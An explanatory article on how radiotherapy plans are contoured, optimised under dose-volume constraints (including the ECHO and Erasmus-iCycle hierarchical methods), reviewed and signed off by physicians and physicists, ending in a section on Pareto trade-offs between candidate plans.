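# Radiotherapy planning with physician approval: how plans are optimised, documented and signed off

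## How a radiotherapy plan is made and who approves it

Radiotherapy treats cancer with high-energy radiation, which damages the DNA of tumour cells but also harms the healthy tissue it passes through. More than half of all people with cancer receive it at some point, according to Chow, in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026). Usually a machine called a linear accelerator turns around the patient and sends beams through the tumour from many directions, so the dose builds up where the beams cross. Physicists measure absorbed dose in gray (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. Clinics usually split the dose into fractions, one per treatment session.

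A radiotherapy plan is the set of machine settings for one patient, together with the dose those settings should produce. Staff make the plan in a treatment planning system, software that computes dose and searches for settings that deliver it. The radiation oncologist is the physician in charge. The planner, often a specialist called a dosimetrist, builds the plan. A medical physicist is responsible for its technical soundness, and radiation therapists position the patient and run the machine. Titles and duties vary slightly between countries.

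A man with localised prostate cancer might receive 60 Gy in 20 fractions (sessions) of 3 Gy each. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) report this schedule and one other from Heidelberg University Hospital in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*. They timed the ordinary planning of 22 such patients there.

### Scan, contours and prescription

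The oncologist first writes an order for a planning CT scan, which is taken with the man in the position he will hold during treatment. The order states how he lies, what keeps him still, whether he needs a full bladder and an empty rectum, and whether he has an implanted device or has had radiotherapy before. The therapists at the scanner check his identity and signed consent. Ideally, the oncologist has already drafted the prescription, with the dose and number of fractions, and finalises it once a plan exists. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), recommends this sequence as part of a minimum standard for clinics.

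The tumour and organs are then outlined on the scan, and these outlines are called contours. At Heidelberg, software drafts the organ contours, technologists correct them where necessary, and a board-certified oncologist reviews the result. The organs at risk, meaning healthy organs whose dose the plan must limit, are here the bladder, the rectum and the heads of the thigh bones. Outlining them took 20 minutes on average.

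The oncologist then draws the clinical target volume (CTV), the tissue they intend to treat. For this man it is the prostate, perhaps with the seminal vesicles behind it if his cancer is more likely to spread. CT shows the edge of the prostate rather poorly, so oncologists use other images when they have them; 10 of the 22 Heidelberg patients had an MRI. Reviewing the organs and drawing the target took 37 minutes, longer than any other step.

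The prostate shifts as the bladder and rectum fill, and the patient's position varies slightly across the twenty treatment sessions. To allow for this, the planner adds a margin around the CTV to create the planning target volume (PTV). *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete planning directive for a 60 Gy prostate treatment. A planning directive is the written statement of prescribed doses, margins and organ limits for a type of case or a patient. This one sets the margin at 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. Clinics keep the margin thin at the back because the rectum lies there.

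Under the AAPM guideline, the oncologist alone is responsible for the prescription and the outline of the tumour. The oncologist may let the planner draw the PTV and the organs at risk, with clear written instructions, but must personally draw any organ that the scan does not show clearly. The oncologist must also review and approve every contour before approving a plan. A standing directive can cover standard cases. For unusual cases, such as a second course of radiation to the same region, the oncologist writes limits for that patient.

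### Reading a dose-volume histogram

Almost every limit in a directive refers to a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing what share of an organ or target receives at least a given dose. Dose is on the horizontal axis and the share of the volume is on the vertical axis. Each contour has its own curve, which starts at 100%, because the whole volume receives at least 0 Gy, and falls as the dose rises.

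*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual notation for dose and volume. D followed by a percentage is the dose that at least that percentage of the volume receives, and V followed by a dose is the volume that receives at least that dose.

The directive in Court and colleagues requires a D98% of at least 57 Gy for the prostate PTV. To check this, a planner finds 98% on the vertical axis of the dose-volume histogram, goes across to the target's curve and reads off the dose below. If that dose is 58.4 Gy, 98% of the target receives at least 58.4 Gy and the plan meets the requirement. Because 57 Gy is 95% of the prescribed 60 Gy, no more than 2 cubic centimetres of a 100 cubic centimetre target may receive less than 95% of the prescription.

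The directive allows no more than 3% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy or more (V60Gy ≤ 3%). This share is the height of the rectum's curve at 60 Gy on the dose axis. In a rectum of 70 cubic centimetres, 3% is 2.1 cubic centimetres. Planners treat this mandatory limit as a hard constraint, which a plan must meet, and the directive's optimal value of 1% as a goal to approach. A plan at 2.5% meets the limit but misses the goal. The directive also sets mandatory limits for the rectum at six lower doses, including no more than 50% of the organ at 40 Gy.

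Covering the target conflicts with sparing the rectum where the rear margin of the PTV reaches into the front wall of the rectum. Tissue in this overlap counts on both dose-volume curves, so the planner would raise the dose there to cover the target but lower it to spare the rectum.

A histogram does not show where in the organ the dose falls, so two plans with identical curves can have their hottest spots in different places. It also depends on how the structure is outlined. In four of their plans, Court and colleagues deliberately used a 3 mm margin instead of the directive's. For the same dose, the prostate's median D98% was 59.0 Gy on the PTVs used in planning, which met the lower limit of 57 Gy, but 56.2 Gy on the PTVs that the directive called for, which did not.

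### The two loops of ordinary planning

Once the contours and limits are in place, the planner sets up the beams. At Heidelberg, the accelerator makes two full turns around the patient, irradiating as it moves, while metal leaves continually reshape the beam. The planning system models this at every 4 degrees, or about 180 positions in all, each with its own arrangement of leaves. These are too many to choose by hand, so the planner enters the desired doses and the system uses mathematical optimisation to search for settings that come as close to them as the machine allows.

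The planner usually has to revise the first result. Jafar and Jia (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*, describe ordinary planning as two loops. In the first, the planner works with the software, adjusting the objectives and rerunning the search. For example, the planner may tighten the objective for the rectum because its dose is too high, then find that the target has lost coverage and adjust again. In the second, the planner works with the people who evaluate the plan, mainly the oncologist, with the physicist advising on technical points. If the oncologist wants a lower bladder dose, the planner has to translate that request into new objectives and run the search again. If no plan meets all the limits, the planner and oncologist agree on a compromise and the planner documents it.

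Jafar and Jia write that the first loop takes hours and that the second can extend the work to days or longer in complex cases. They are arguing for an AI planner that physicians would instruct directly, and their figures fit hard cases better than this one. The Heidelberg technologists needed 31 minutes on average to plan a prostate treatment. The whole process, from the first organ contour to the finished plan, took 87 minutes (range 70 to 130).

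Patients wait far longer than that. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) evaluated 626 patients' treatment in eight departments for NHS England. The median time from planning scan to first treatment was 15 days where staff drew the organs by hand and 17 days where AI software drew them, but the difference was not significant. The software had its outlines ready on the day of the scan, while manual ones took a median of four days. But departments had booked their review sessions in advance at regular intervals, and both groups finished review at a median of seven days. Another five or six days then passed between the finished plan and the first session. Faster contouring or planning does little for patients if the results then sit in a queue. No department switched to AI during the study, so the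 two groups also differed in place and period, and the comparison could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Results also vary from planner to planner because nobody knows what the best possible plan for a given patient looks like, so planners in the first loop can't tell when to stop. A planner may meet every limit and stop there, though another hour of work would have spared more of the rectum. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study by Nelms and colleagues in which planners at different institutions worked to the same, very specific dose-volume objectives. The quality of their plans still differed widely, and the planners' skill explained the differences better than their equipment did. Jafar and Jia write that plan quality also depends on the time allotted and the communication between planner and physician. They cite an analysis of a clinical trial, RTOG-0126, in which 9.1%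 of patients received plans with complication risks 10% higher than necessary.

Some of the variation arises before the planner starts. Heidelberg oncologists reviewed targets without knowing their origin. Of those that colleagues had drawn in the usual way, they rated 64% "good" and the other 36% "acceptable".

### From the physician's approval to the first session

The oncologist approves the plan as a medical decision, after checking the curves against the directive and then reviewing the dose on the scan to see how tightly the high-dose region follows the target and where the hot spots lie. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that physicians often see only one plan, for a target that someone else may have drawn. They then decide whether that plan is acceptable, but have little basis for judging whether a better one was possible. Xia and colleagues nonetheless hold the oncologist ultimately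 responsible for the quality of the plan, including all contours, the coverage of the target and the dose to each organ.

A medical physicist then reviews the plan to confirm that it belongs to this patient and this scan, that its dose and fractions match the prescription, and that the isocentre (the point around which the machine turns) agrees with the marks on his skin. A second, independent dose calculation should differ from the first by less than 5%. The physicist approves the plan on these technical grounds but has no authority over the prescription.

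There is less agreement on how far the review should assess medical quality. The AAPM guideline focuses on whether the plan and chart are correct and does not address which dose goals are best. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM Technical Standard for External-Beam Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* suggests that reviewers also check whether the margins are realistic for the way the organ moves and whether the doses meet the physician's objectives. Checklists also differ in length. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* gives the number of items for the physicist as 44 in the AAPM's minimum guideline and 135 in its fuller report.

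Someone other than the planner should review the plan. If a clinic's only physicist made the plan, Xia and colleagues recommend that a certified dosimetrist check it independently. In an emergency at night, if the hospital has no physicist on call, the oncologist may do the first review alone, and a physicist checks the plan on the next working day.

The plan then goes to the treatment record system, which holds the prescription and machine settings and records each session. In many clinics this system is a separate database, and the planner transfers the settings, the reference images and any shift in the patient's position. The physicist checks that everything arrived correctly and that the right people have approved the plan. If someone revokes an approval, treatment must not go ahead.

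Therapists make the last check before the first session. They compare the dose, fractions, energy and body side in the plan with those in the record, look for the signed prescription and consent and the completed physics review, and check that the machine will not hit the patient or the couch. Much of this repeats the physicist's work, and Xia and colleagues intend that overlap for critical items such as the prescription and the isocentre. Therapists confirm that the people responsible for approving the dose have done so, but do not approve it themselves. The American College of Radiology asks clinics to leave enough time between the finished plan and the first session for the physicist and at least one therapist to review the plan thoughtfully.

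Then the therapists position the patient, take images to line him up with the plan, and deliver the first 3 Gy fraction. Only the oncologist can approve those images. A physicist or a delegate checks the chart again at least once every five fractions. A change to the dose per fraction counts as a new plan and restarts the review.

### Contouring, planning and the whole chain

Different steps in this sequence can be automated, and a clinic that "uses AI" may mean any of them. In automated contouring, software outlines the organs at risk and sometimes the target, and people do the rest. Automated planning starts from finished contours and replaces the planner's repeated adjustments in the planning software. Many such tools rely on dose prediction, in which a model trained on past plans estimates the dose achievable for a new patient. The planning system then searches for machine settings that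 reproduce that dose. Other tools follow fixed rules based on what human planners do.

Whole-chain automation combines contouring and planning with no human step between them. At Heidelberg, a user selected the patient's risk profile and dose schedule, and a script produced contours and a plan in about 9 minutes, compared with 87 minutes by the ordinary route. The study by Court and colleagues used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A user enters the prescription, targets and margins in a form, someone with an oncologist's rights approves it, and the software does everything up to the finished plan.

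This last kind changes the oncologist's role the most. The physician used to draw the target and now reviews one that software drew. Neugebauer and colleagues therefore call for a mandatory physician review of the contours and then the dose, because a target drawn too small may leave part of the tumour underdosed. The histogram would not show this, since the software computes it from the same undersized outline.

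AI contouring software is already in routine use. In *ROECSG report*, a survey that Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026) ran from July to November 2025, 68 of 80 respondents used AI, 60 of them for contouring and 16 for treatment planning. The respondents came from a physics mailing list and a professional meeting, so the share using AI is probably higher than in the field as a whole, but the gap between contouring and planning is wide enough to take seriously. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, about two thirds reported using AI contouring routinely.

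People still correct most AI contours. In the English departments, first reviewers passed 15.9% of AI contour sets without edits and made minor edits to 64.4%; the rest needed moderate or major edits. Prostate and head-and-neck cases needed the most editing. Oncologists had reviewed all the manual contours, but they did the first review of only 38% of the AI contours, while dosimetrists did 43%. Under the American guideline, an oncologist would still have to approve those contours before approving the plan.

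Recent reviews disagree somewhat about how far automated planning has entered clinical practice. Chow counts planning tools that learn from past plans, along with contouring, among the most mature uses of AI and says both are increasingly part of clinical practice. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) reports that wide clinical use remains limited and relies on simple methods. Advanced methods are mostly confined to the large academic centres that built them, partly because commercial planning systems often cannot integrate them directly. The 16 planning users among Sohn's 68 fit the second account better. Automation of the whole chain is at an earlier stage. The prototype in Houston was not yet in clinical use in September 2026, and at Heidelberg staff made a conventional plan for every patient before the script ran.

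## Optimising a plan under written constraints

When the planner enters the desired doses and starts the search, the treatment planning system works on a simplified model of the treatment. The model splits each beam into narrow pencils of radiation, or beamlets, and the patient's body into small blocks, or voxels. For every beamlet and every voxel, the system calculates the dose that one unit of beamlet intensity would deliver there. These numbers form the dose matrix A. With x as the list of beamlet intensities and d as the list of voxel doses, the whole model is

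d = Ax, where no entry of x is below zero.

Beamlet intensities cannot be negative because a beam can only add dose to tissue, not remove it. A voxel's dose is the sum of the beamlets' contributions, and doubling a beamlet's intensity doubles its contribution. Fu, Ungun and colleagues (2018), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Radiation Treatment Planning with Dose Constraints*, point out that every common way of calculating dose, from quick approximations to detailed simulation, yields a matrix that relates intensities to doses in this way once the beams' positions and shapes are fixed.

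Choosing x is difficult, partly because it is so large. Fu and colleagues' head-and-neck example has 360 beam shapes and 270,000 voxels in 17 structures. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the problems have more than 100,000 variables and 500,000 constraints and must be solved in an hour or two, according to its slides *Automated and Clinically Optimal Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy* (2021).

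### Weighted penalties and hard constraints

No choice of x gives the tumour its full dose and everything else none, so the software needs a rule for choosing among imperfect plans. One common rule is to choose the x with the lowest weighted sum of penalties. In Fu and colleagues' version, each target voxel adds a penalty for every gray below the prescription and another for every gray above it, each voxel in a healthy organ adds a penalty for any dose at all, and every structure has its own weights.

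Many planning systems square the deviations, so that one large deviation is penalised more heavily than several small ones. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) describes such a system, modelled on the documentation of Eclipse, a widely used commercial product. Each organ has a weight, a threshold dose and a volume to which the threshold applies. A planner adjusts settings like these in the first loop of ordinary planning.

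A hard constraint stays out of the total altogether and removes every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is elsewhere.

A toy case with two beamlets shows how much this matters. Suppose a tumour in the neck lies between the spinal cord and a parotid gland, one of the large salivary glands. Each beamlet gives the tumour 1 Gy per unit of intensity, but the first passes close to the cord and the second close to the parotid:

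- tumour = x₁ + x₂ = 60 Gy
- cord = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂
- parotid = 0.1x₁ + 0.7x₂

The two intensities must add up to 60, so choosing one determines the other. Each unit shifted from the second beamlet to the first raises the cord dose by 0.4 Gy and lowers the parotid dose by 0.6 Gy.

If the oncologist sets a cord limit of 24 Gy and asks for the lowest parotid dose within that limit, the software raises x₁ until the cord reaches 24 Gy, at x₁ = 30. The parotid then also receives 24 Gy.

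With linear penalties and no limit, the software minimises the cord dose times its weight plus the parotid dose times its weight. If the cord's weight is less than 1.5 times the parotid's, shifting intensity to the first beamlet always lowers this total, so the optimum is x₁ = 60, with 36 Gy to the cord and 6 Gy to the parotid. If the ratio is above 1.5, the optimum is x₁ = 0, with 12 Gy to the cord and 42 Gy to the parotid. Changing the ratio from 1.49 to 1.51 therefore moves the plan from one extreme to the other. At exactly 1.5, every split between the beamlets gives the same total, so no pair of weights makes the plan with 24 Gy to each organ the only optimum.

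Squaring the penalties removes the jump. A ratio of 1 then gives 27.7 Gy to the cord and 18.5 Gy to the parotid, a ratio of 1.5 gives 24 Gy to both, and a ratio of 2 gives 21.2 Gy to the cord and 28.2 Gy to the parotid. But the planner can find out which doses a ratio gives only by running the search, and the result holds only for this patient. A second patient's cord lies a little closer to both beams, so that cord = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. The same squared penalties with a ratio of 1.5 now give the cord 27.6 Gy. A limit of 24 Gy on the cord still gives it 24 Gy, but the parotid then receives 33 Gy.

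A stated limit is easier to audit than a weight. A reviewer can compare the plan's maximum cord dose with the 24 Gy limit in the planning directive. A weight ratio of 1.5 has no unit and no counterpart in the directive, so the reviewer has to judge it by the resulting doses. The reviewer cannot tell from a cord dose of 27.6 Gy whether the anatomy required that dose or the planner chose a poor ratio.

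In *OpenGray*, Nusrat and Thind (2026) tested a rule-based planning script on 25 head-and-neck cases that each already had a plan meeting every mandatory goal. The script set objectives from the clinical goals and adjusted their priorities after each search. In six cases, its plan missed at least one mandatory goal. Allowing 5,000 iterations per search instead of 500 left the same six plans deficient and changed the target dose by less than 0.02 Gy, because the searches had already found the best plans for badly chosen objectives.

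Limits also have a weakness, because a plan scores no better for going below them. In the toy case the cord stays at exactly 24 Gy, even if the oncologist would gladly accept a slightly higher parotid dose to bring it down to 20 Gy. Practical methods therefore combine limits with another rule for the doses below them.

### What dose-volume limits do to the search

Software can find the best plan more reliably when the problem is convex. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, and its penalty is no higher than the same weighted average of their penalties. A plan that no small change can improve is therefore the best plan overall, so the search can't get stuck on a worse one. The software can also compute a lower bound on the penalty of any allowed plan. It stops when the current plan's penalty is close to that bound, because the plan is then provably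 close to the best possible.

Limits on the maximum, minimum or mean dose keep the problem convex, and so do the usual linear and squared penalties. *Warm-IP* (Aslani, Tefagh and colleagues, 2026) solved 60 such problems from lung cancer patients, with hundreds of thousands of constraints, in an average of 47 seconds each and with no failures. MOSEK, a commercial solver, averaged 55 seconds but failed on 23% of the cases, while its competitor Gurobi solved them all in roughly 240 seconds each. A clinic therefore has to check that its solver finished, even when the problem is convex.

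Dose-volume limits make the set of allowed plans non-convex. For example, if an organ has two voxels and at most one may receive more than 15 Gy, a plan that gives them 40 and 0 Gy is allowed, as is one that gives them 0 and 40 Gy. Averaging the two plans gives each voxel 20 Gy, which violates the limit.

The trouble is that the limit leaves open which part of the organ takes the high dose. Memorial Sloan Kettering's slides give the example of a lung of which at most 30% may receive more than 10 Gy. If the lung had only 100 voxels, there would be about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose the 30, and a real lung has thousands. The exact formulation gives each voxel a yes-or-no variable y. In *Quantum-Inspired Hamiltonian Descent for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026) it looks like this, with U as the threshold dose and M as a dose that no voxel can exceed:

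dose to the voxel ≤ U + (M − U)y

The dose to a voxel with y = 0 must stay at or below U, while the dose to a voxel with y = 1 may go up to M. Another constraint limits the number of voxels with y = 1 to the permitted share. This formulation is exact but slow to solve. The New York team needed about 15 hours to solve it, compared with 3 minutes using its own shortcut.

Fu and colleagues replace the limit on how many voxels may exceed a threshold dose with a stricter, convex limit. The original limit counts a voxel as 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Their method uses a sloping count that is never lower than the original count. With a threshold of 20 Gy and a slope of 0.1 per gray, a voxel counts as 0 at 10 Gy, 0.5 at 15 Gy, 1 at 20 Gy and 2 at 30 Gy. Any plan that meets the stricter limit therefore also meets the original. The software chooses the slope as part of the search.

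The method was tested on the head-and-neck case, where the target had a prescription of 66 Gy. Without limits, a few parts of the target received nearly 95 Gy. A limit was then added that allowed no more than 20% of the target to exceed 70 Gy. The first search used an approximation stricter than this limit, so its plan was about half a gray below what the limit allowed. A second search used that plan to choose which voxels had to stay below 70 Gy and dropped the approximation. Its plan met the limit exactly and also lowered the dose to one parotid and one cochlea (part of the inner ear). Neither search guarantees the best possible plan under the original limit, but both guarantee that the plan meets the limit in the model.

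### ECHO at Memorial Sloan Kettering

When goals conflict and weights are hard to interpret, planners can instead rank the goals and address them one at a time. Clark, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *IMRT treatment planning for prostate cancer using prioritized prescription optimization*, arranged the planning goals in an absolute hierarchy and solved it from the top down. Memorial Sloan Kettering has used another hierarchical method, ECHO (expedited constrained hierarchical optimization), on patients since April 2017. Zarepisheh, Hong and colleagues published that method in 2019 in *Automated intensity modulated treatment planning*.

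The planner prepares the contours and beams as usual and then launches ECHO from Eclipse. ECHO treats the critical limits as hard constraints from the first search onwards. *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* (Dahiya, Jhanwar and colleagues, 2021) lists these limits for lung cancer treated with 60 Gy in 30 fractions. The spinal cord may receive at most 50 Gy at any point, the mean dose may not exceed 21 Gy in the lungs or 20 Gy in the heart, and no more than 37% of the lungs may receive 20 Gy or more.

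Within those limits, the first search makes target coverage as good as possible. The second lowers the dose to the organs at risk and is allowed to worsen that coverage only slightly. In the 2019 version, a third search then smooths the pattern of beam intensities, because the metal leaves reproduce a jagged pattern poorly. It is also allowed to worsen the earlier results slightly. Without these allowances, the later searches would usually have almost no plans to choose from.

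The plan still consists of ideal beamlet intensities at this point. Eclipse works out the leaf movements and recalculates the dose in full, including scattered radiation that the simplified matrix leaves out. The recalculated dose differs from Ax by some amount Δ in each voxel. ECHO then runs a correction step, which the hospital's slides write as

minimise F(x) + Σ λₖ gₖ(Ax + Δ), with x close to the previous solution.

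F is the objective of the preceding search, each g measures how far the corrected dose Ax + Δ is from one of the limits, and each λ is the weight on that limit. Because the limits are now terms in the total, ECHO does use weighted penalties for this last adjustment, but it computes the weights itself and searches only among plans near one that met the limits. Eclipse then calculates the final dose, and the planner checks it against the clinical criteria.

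The 2019 paper compared ECHO plans with the plans used to treat 75 patients with tumours beside the spine. On average, the dose reaching 95% of the target was 1% higher with ECHO, and the maximum dose was 6% lower for the cord and 14% lower for the oesophagus. An index of how tightly the high dose follows the target improved by 15%, while the dose to the skin rose by 3%. These are good results for a step that needs no manual tuning. However, the original plans used rotating arcs and ECHO used beams from fixed directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimisation method. ECHO's developers ran the comparison themselves, and it measured doses, not patient outcomes.

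Use of the system has since grown. A conference poster, *Automated IMRT Treatment Planning using Expedited Constrained Hierarchical Optimization (ECHO)*, reported just over 500 treated cases by June 2018. By October 2022, the total was more than 6,000 patients and 6,764 plans, with a median of 27 minutes to produce a plan, according to *Automated clinical-criteria-driven optimal planning* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The most recent figure, from the European radiotherapy society ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), is more than 10,000 treatments. Over 2,000 of these were repeat courses near the spine, where the tissue has already absorbed dose and standard limits may not apply. Planning time fell from a full day to about half a day. This includes more than the 27 minutes of computing, partly because some plans are rerun.

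Hong and colleagues found that ECHO needed only one run for 88% of prostate plans, 80% of plans for patients with a few metastases, 63% of plans for tumours beside the spine and 61% of lung plans. Staff commonly ran it again because the first plan had missed some criteria, or because they had changed the beams, the criteria or a contour. More than a third of the lung and spine plans therefore needed another run, despite the hard constraints and automatic search. These reruns are probably easier to follow than rounds of ordinary planning, because the planner may adjust only a limited number of parameters.

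Nearly all of this evidence comes from the hospital that built ECHO, which validates the system separately for each type of prescription before using it on patients. Pulse 2.0's *Lumonus Partners With Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center To Advance Treatment Planning* reports a partnership with the software company Lumonus that is meant to bring ECHO to other clinics. Results from those clinics would be a better test of how well its templates work outside the hospital.

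### The Erasmus-iCycle wish-list

Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, developed a finer-grained version of the same idea. *iCycle*, the paper that introduced the algorithm in 2012, calls the clinic's instructions a wish-list. The list contains hard constraints and ranked objectives. The ranks set the order of priority but not how much more one objective matters than the next. A clinic writes one list for each type of tumour and uses it for every patient with that type.

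Fjellanger, Hysing and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE*, give a complete list for lung cancer from Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway. Its main entries are these:

| Rank | Structure | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Spinal canal | Maximum 47 Gy |
| Hard constraint | Brachial plexus (nerves to the arm) | Maximum 60 Gy |
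| 1 | Target | Sufficient coverage |
| 2 | Lungs | Mean dose 19 Gy |
| 6 | Lungs | Mean dose 13 Gy |
| 7 | Heart | Mean dose 13 Gy |
| 8 | Oesophagus | Mean dose 18 Gy |
| 11, 12, 13 | Lungs, then heart, then oesophagus | Mean dose as near zero as possible |

The objectives at the remaining ranks limit the dose in shells of tissue around the target, and further constraints cap the dose in the target and near the skin.

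The lungs appear three times because the algorithm goes through the list in two rounds and, in the first, sets no limit stricter than the goal. Suppose it reaches rank 6 and finds that the mean lung dose could fall to 11 Gy. It fixes the limit at the goal of 13 Gy, which leaves room to spare the heart. If the lowest dose it can achieve is 15 Gy, it fixes the limit slightly above that. Each limit then constrains every objective further down the list. In the second round, the algorithm pushes each objective as low as it will go, except those, such as target coverage, for which the clinic has marked a value as sufficient. In the example, it now lowers the mean lung dose to 11 Gy if that is still possible.

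An oncologist and an experienced planner at Haukeland set the order and the goals by reviewing trial plans for five patients, then made final adjustments using another four. This put their judgement in a table that colleagues can read and dispute, whereas ordinary planning would have spread it over hundreds of separate sessions. But the strict order is inflexible and protects a small benefit to the lungs even in a patient whose heart would gain far more from the opposite choice. The list does not specify how much lung benefit to give up for a given benefit to the heart.

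The wish-list method is also available in a commercial planning system, Monaco. *Fully automated volumetric modulated arc therapy technique for radiation therapy* used this version, called mCycle, to plan breast cancer treatments.

### When no plan can meet the limits

Hard constraints can contradict one another. In the toy case, a parotid limit of 20 Gy conflicts with the cord limit of 24 Gy, because the cord limit requires x₁ to be at most 30 and the parotid limit requires it to be at least 36.7. The conflict also follows from the doses alone. The parotid dose plus 1.5 times the cord dose always equals the tumour dose, here 60 Gy, but the two limits allow that sum to reach only 56 Gy.

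For real patients, Nusrat and Thind use a proof that needs nothing but counting. Suppose the target overlaps the mandible, the bone of the lower jaw, and the dose required in the target is higher than the dose allowed in the bone. Every voxel in the overlap then fails one goal or the other. If it gets enough dose for the target, it gets too much for the mandible, and if it is safe for the mandible, the target is underdosed there. Say the two structures share 40 voxels. The target goal tolerates 10 underdosed voxels and the mandible goal tolerates 15 overdosed ones. That makes 25 tolerated failures against at least 40 actual ones, so no plan exists. In general, two such goals are incompatible whenever

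O > m + n,

where O is the number of shared voxels and m and n are the two tolerances.

The proof holds for any machine, any beam arrangement and any amount of computing, because it does not use the dose matrix. It can show that a request is impossible, but not that one is possible. With 20 shared voxels, the count would show no contradiction, but the request could still be impossible because dose cannot drop from a high value to a low one within a millimetre or two. Nusrat and Thind were able to build a provable contradiction for 10 of their 30 test patients. They used these cases to test whether planning agents, software that chooses planning steps itself, would stop and refer an impossible request to a person.

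A solver's report that a problem is infeasible is weaker evidence than the count. Fu and colleagues warn that their stricter stand-in for dose-volume limits can rule out every plan even when some plans meet the original limits. They therefore offer a version with slack, in which the software may loosen each limit and reports by how many gray. In one test, they required at least 66 Gy in 98% of the target and allowed no more than 20% of the cord to exceed 20 Gy, and the solver found no plan without slack. *GPU-accelerated superiorization on constrained physical problems with SupPy* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with an algorithm that moves as far as it can towards meeting the limits, favouring lower penalties along the way. It used planning problems with deliberately contradictory limits, to which many standard solvers do not apply.

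Slack is useful for sign-off because, when no plan can meet every limit, it gives the oncologist a specific violation to accept or refuse, such as 3 Gy over the spinal cord limit. It is also risky, because a limit that software may loosen is no longer a hard constraint, even if it is labelled as one. At Haukeland, the responsible oncologist decided whether to compromise target coverage or the organ limits.

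### Where an optimal plan can still be wrong

ECHO and Erasmus-iCycle both aim for Pareto-optimal plans, in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A plan is Pareto-optimal only for the contours, limits and dose matrix used to compute it. If someone has drawn the cord a few millimetres off, the software spares the wrong tissue. Inputs can also change after a first plan exists. Hong and colleagues found that modified contours were one of the two leading reasons for reruns in prostate cases, as were changed criteria in lung cases.

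The mathematics of optimisation does not determine the right dose limits. For lung cancer treated in 2 Gy fractions, Memorial Sloan Kettering allows up to 50% of the heart to receive 30 Gy or more, whereas Haukeland requires less than 40%. A plan that is optimal under the first limit could therefore be unacceptable under the second. A mistyped limit is worse, because the plan will satisfy it and pass every automatic check against the same number. A reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the number with the written directive, which is easier for limits in gray than for optimisation weights.

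The plan that the machine delivers can still differ from the optimised one. For practical and legal reasons, Erasmus MC does not use Erasmus-iCycle's plans on patients directly, according to *Complementing Prostate SBRT VMAT With a Two-Beam Non-Coplanar IMRT Class Solution*. A commercial planning system, Monaco, first rebuilds them as plans that a machine can deliver. Haukeland used Eclipse for this step, and Eclipse did not treat the limits as hard constraints. With six beams, the results were mostly satisfactory. The dose to the spinal canal slightly exceeded the clinical limit of 50 Gy in two of the 26 patients, although Erasmus-iCycle had used a limit of 47 Gy, and the same happened in two of the manual plans. The excess was in tiny volumes at the edge of the contour, which the team judged acceptable. With four beams, Eclipse could not always reproduce the intended dose, and some plans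 exceeded the limits by more than the clinic would accept, although all of them had met the limits in Erasmus-iCycle.

Nusrat and Thind optimised without any machine constraints, and none of their 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit that the reference plans for the same dataset had observed. The dose matrix is also approximate. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* (2026) allows for errors of up to 2% in the matrix's entries, which is 1 Gy on a cord limit of 50 Gy.

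Both hospitals therefore check the plan again after optimisation. Memorial Sloan Kettering calculates the final dose in Eclipse, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, and takes measurements before treatment. At Haukeland, staff delivered the plans of ten randomly chosen patients to a detector, and all 60 beams passed.

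## Comparing candidate plans and measuring trade-offs

ECHO and Erasmus-iCycle each deliver a single plan, so the oncologist does not see what a slightly different ranking of the goals would have given. The alternatives worth seeing are the other plans in the Pareto set, which contains every Pareto-optimal plan for that patient and is usually infinite. Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, calls this set the Pareto surface because the plans form a surface when each goal has its own axis.

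In the toy case, with a tumour between the spinal cord and a parotid gland, the set is the straight line between the two extreme plans:

parotid dose = 60 − 1.5 × cord dose

Suppose the tumour needs at least 60 Gy and a planner sets both beamlets to 32 units. Each organ then receives 25.6 Gy. That plan is not in the set, because 30 units from each beamlet would still treat the tumour and give each organ only 24 Gy.

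The slope of the line is the trade-off rate. Allowing 1 Gy more to the cord lowers the parotid dose by 1.5 Gy. An oncologist can judge that trade-off directly, unlike a ratio of weights. In real patients the surface usually curves, and each further gray spared in one organ requires a larger increase in another, so a rate holds only close to the plan where the planner measured it. Craft raises this objection to sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the result would change if one limit moved slightly.

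### Sampling the set and moving between plans

Software cannot compute infinitely many plans, so it computes a sample. One way is to cap every goal but one, optimise the remaining one, and repeat with different caps. In the toy case, the software could cap the cord dose at 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 Gy in turn and store the five resulting plans, which have parotid doses of 42, 33, 24, 15 and 6 Gy.

Another way is to vary the weights in a weighted sum of the objectives. If the problem is convex, each search also gives a bound that no plan can beat, and any blend of the stored plans is achievable. The true trade-off surface lies between these bounds and blends, and the software can keep adding plans until the gap is small enough.

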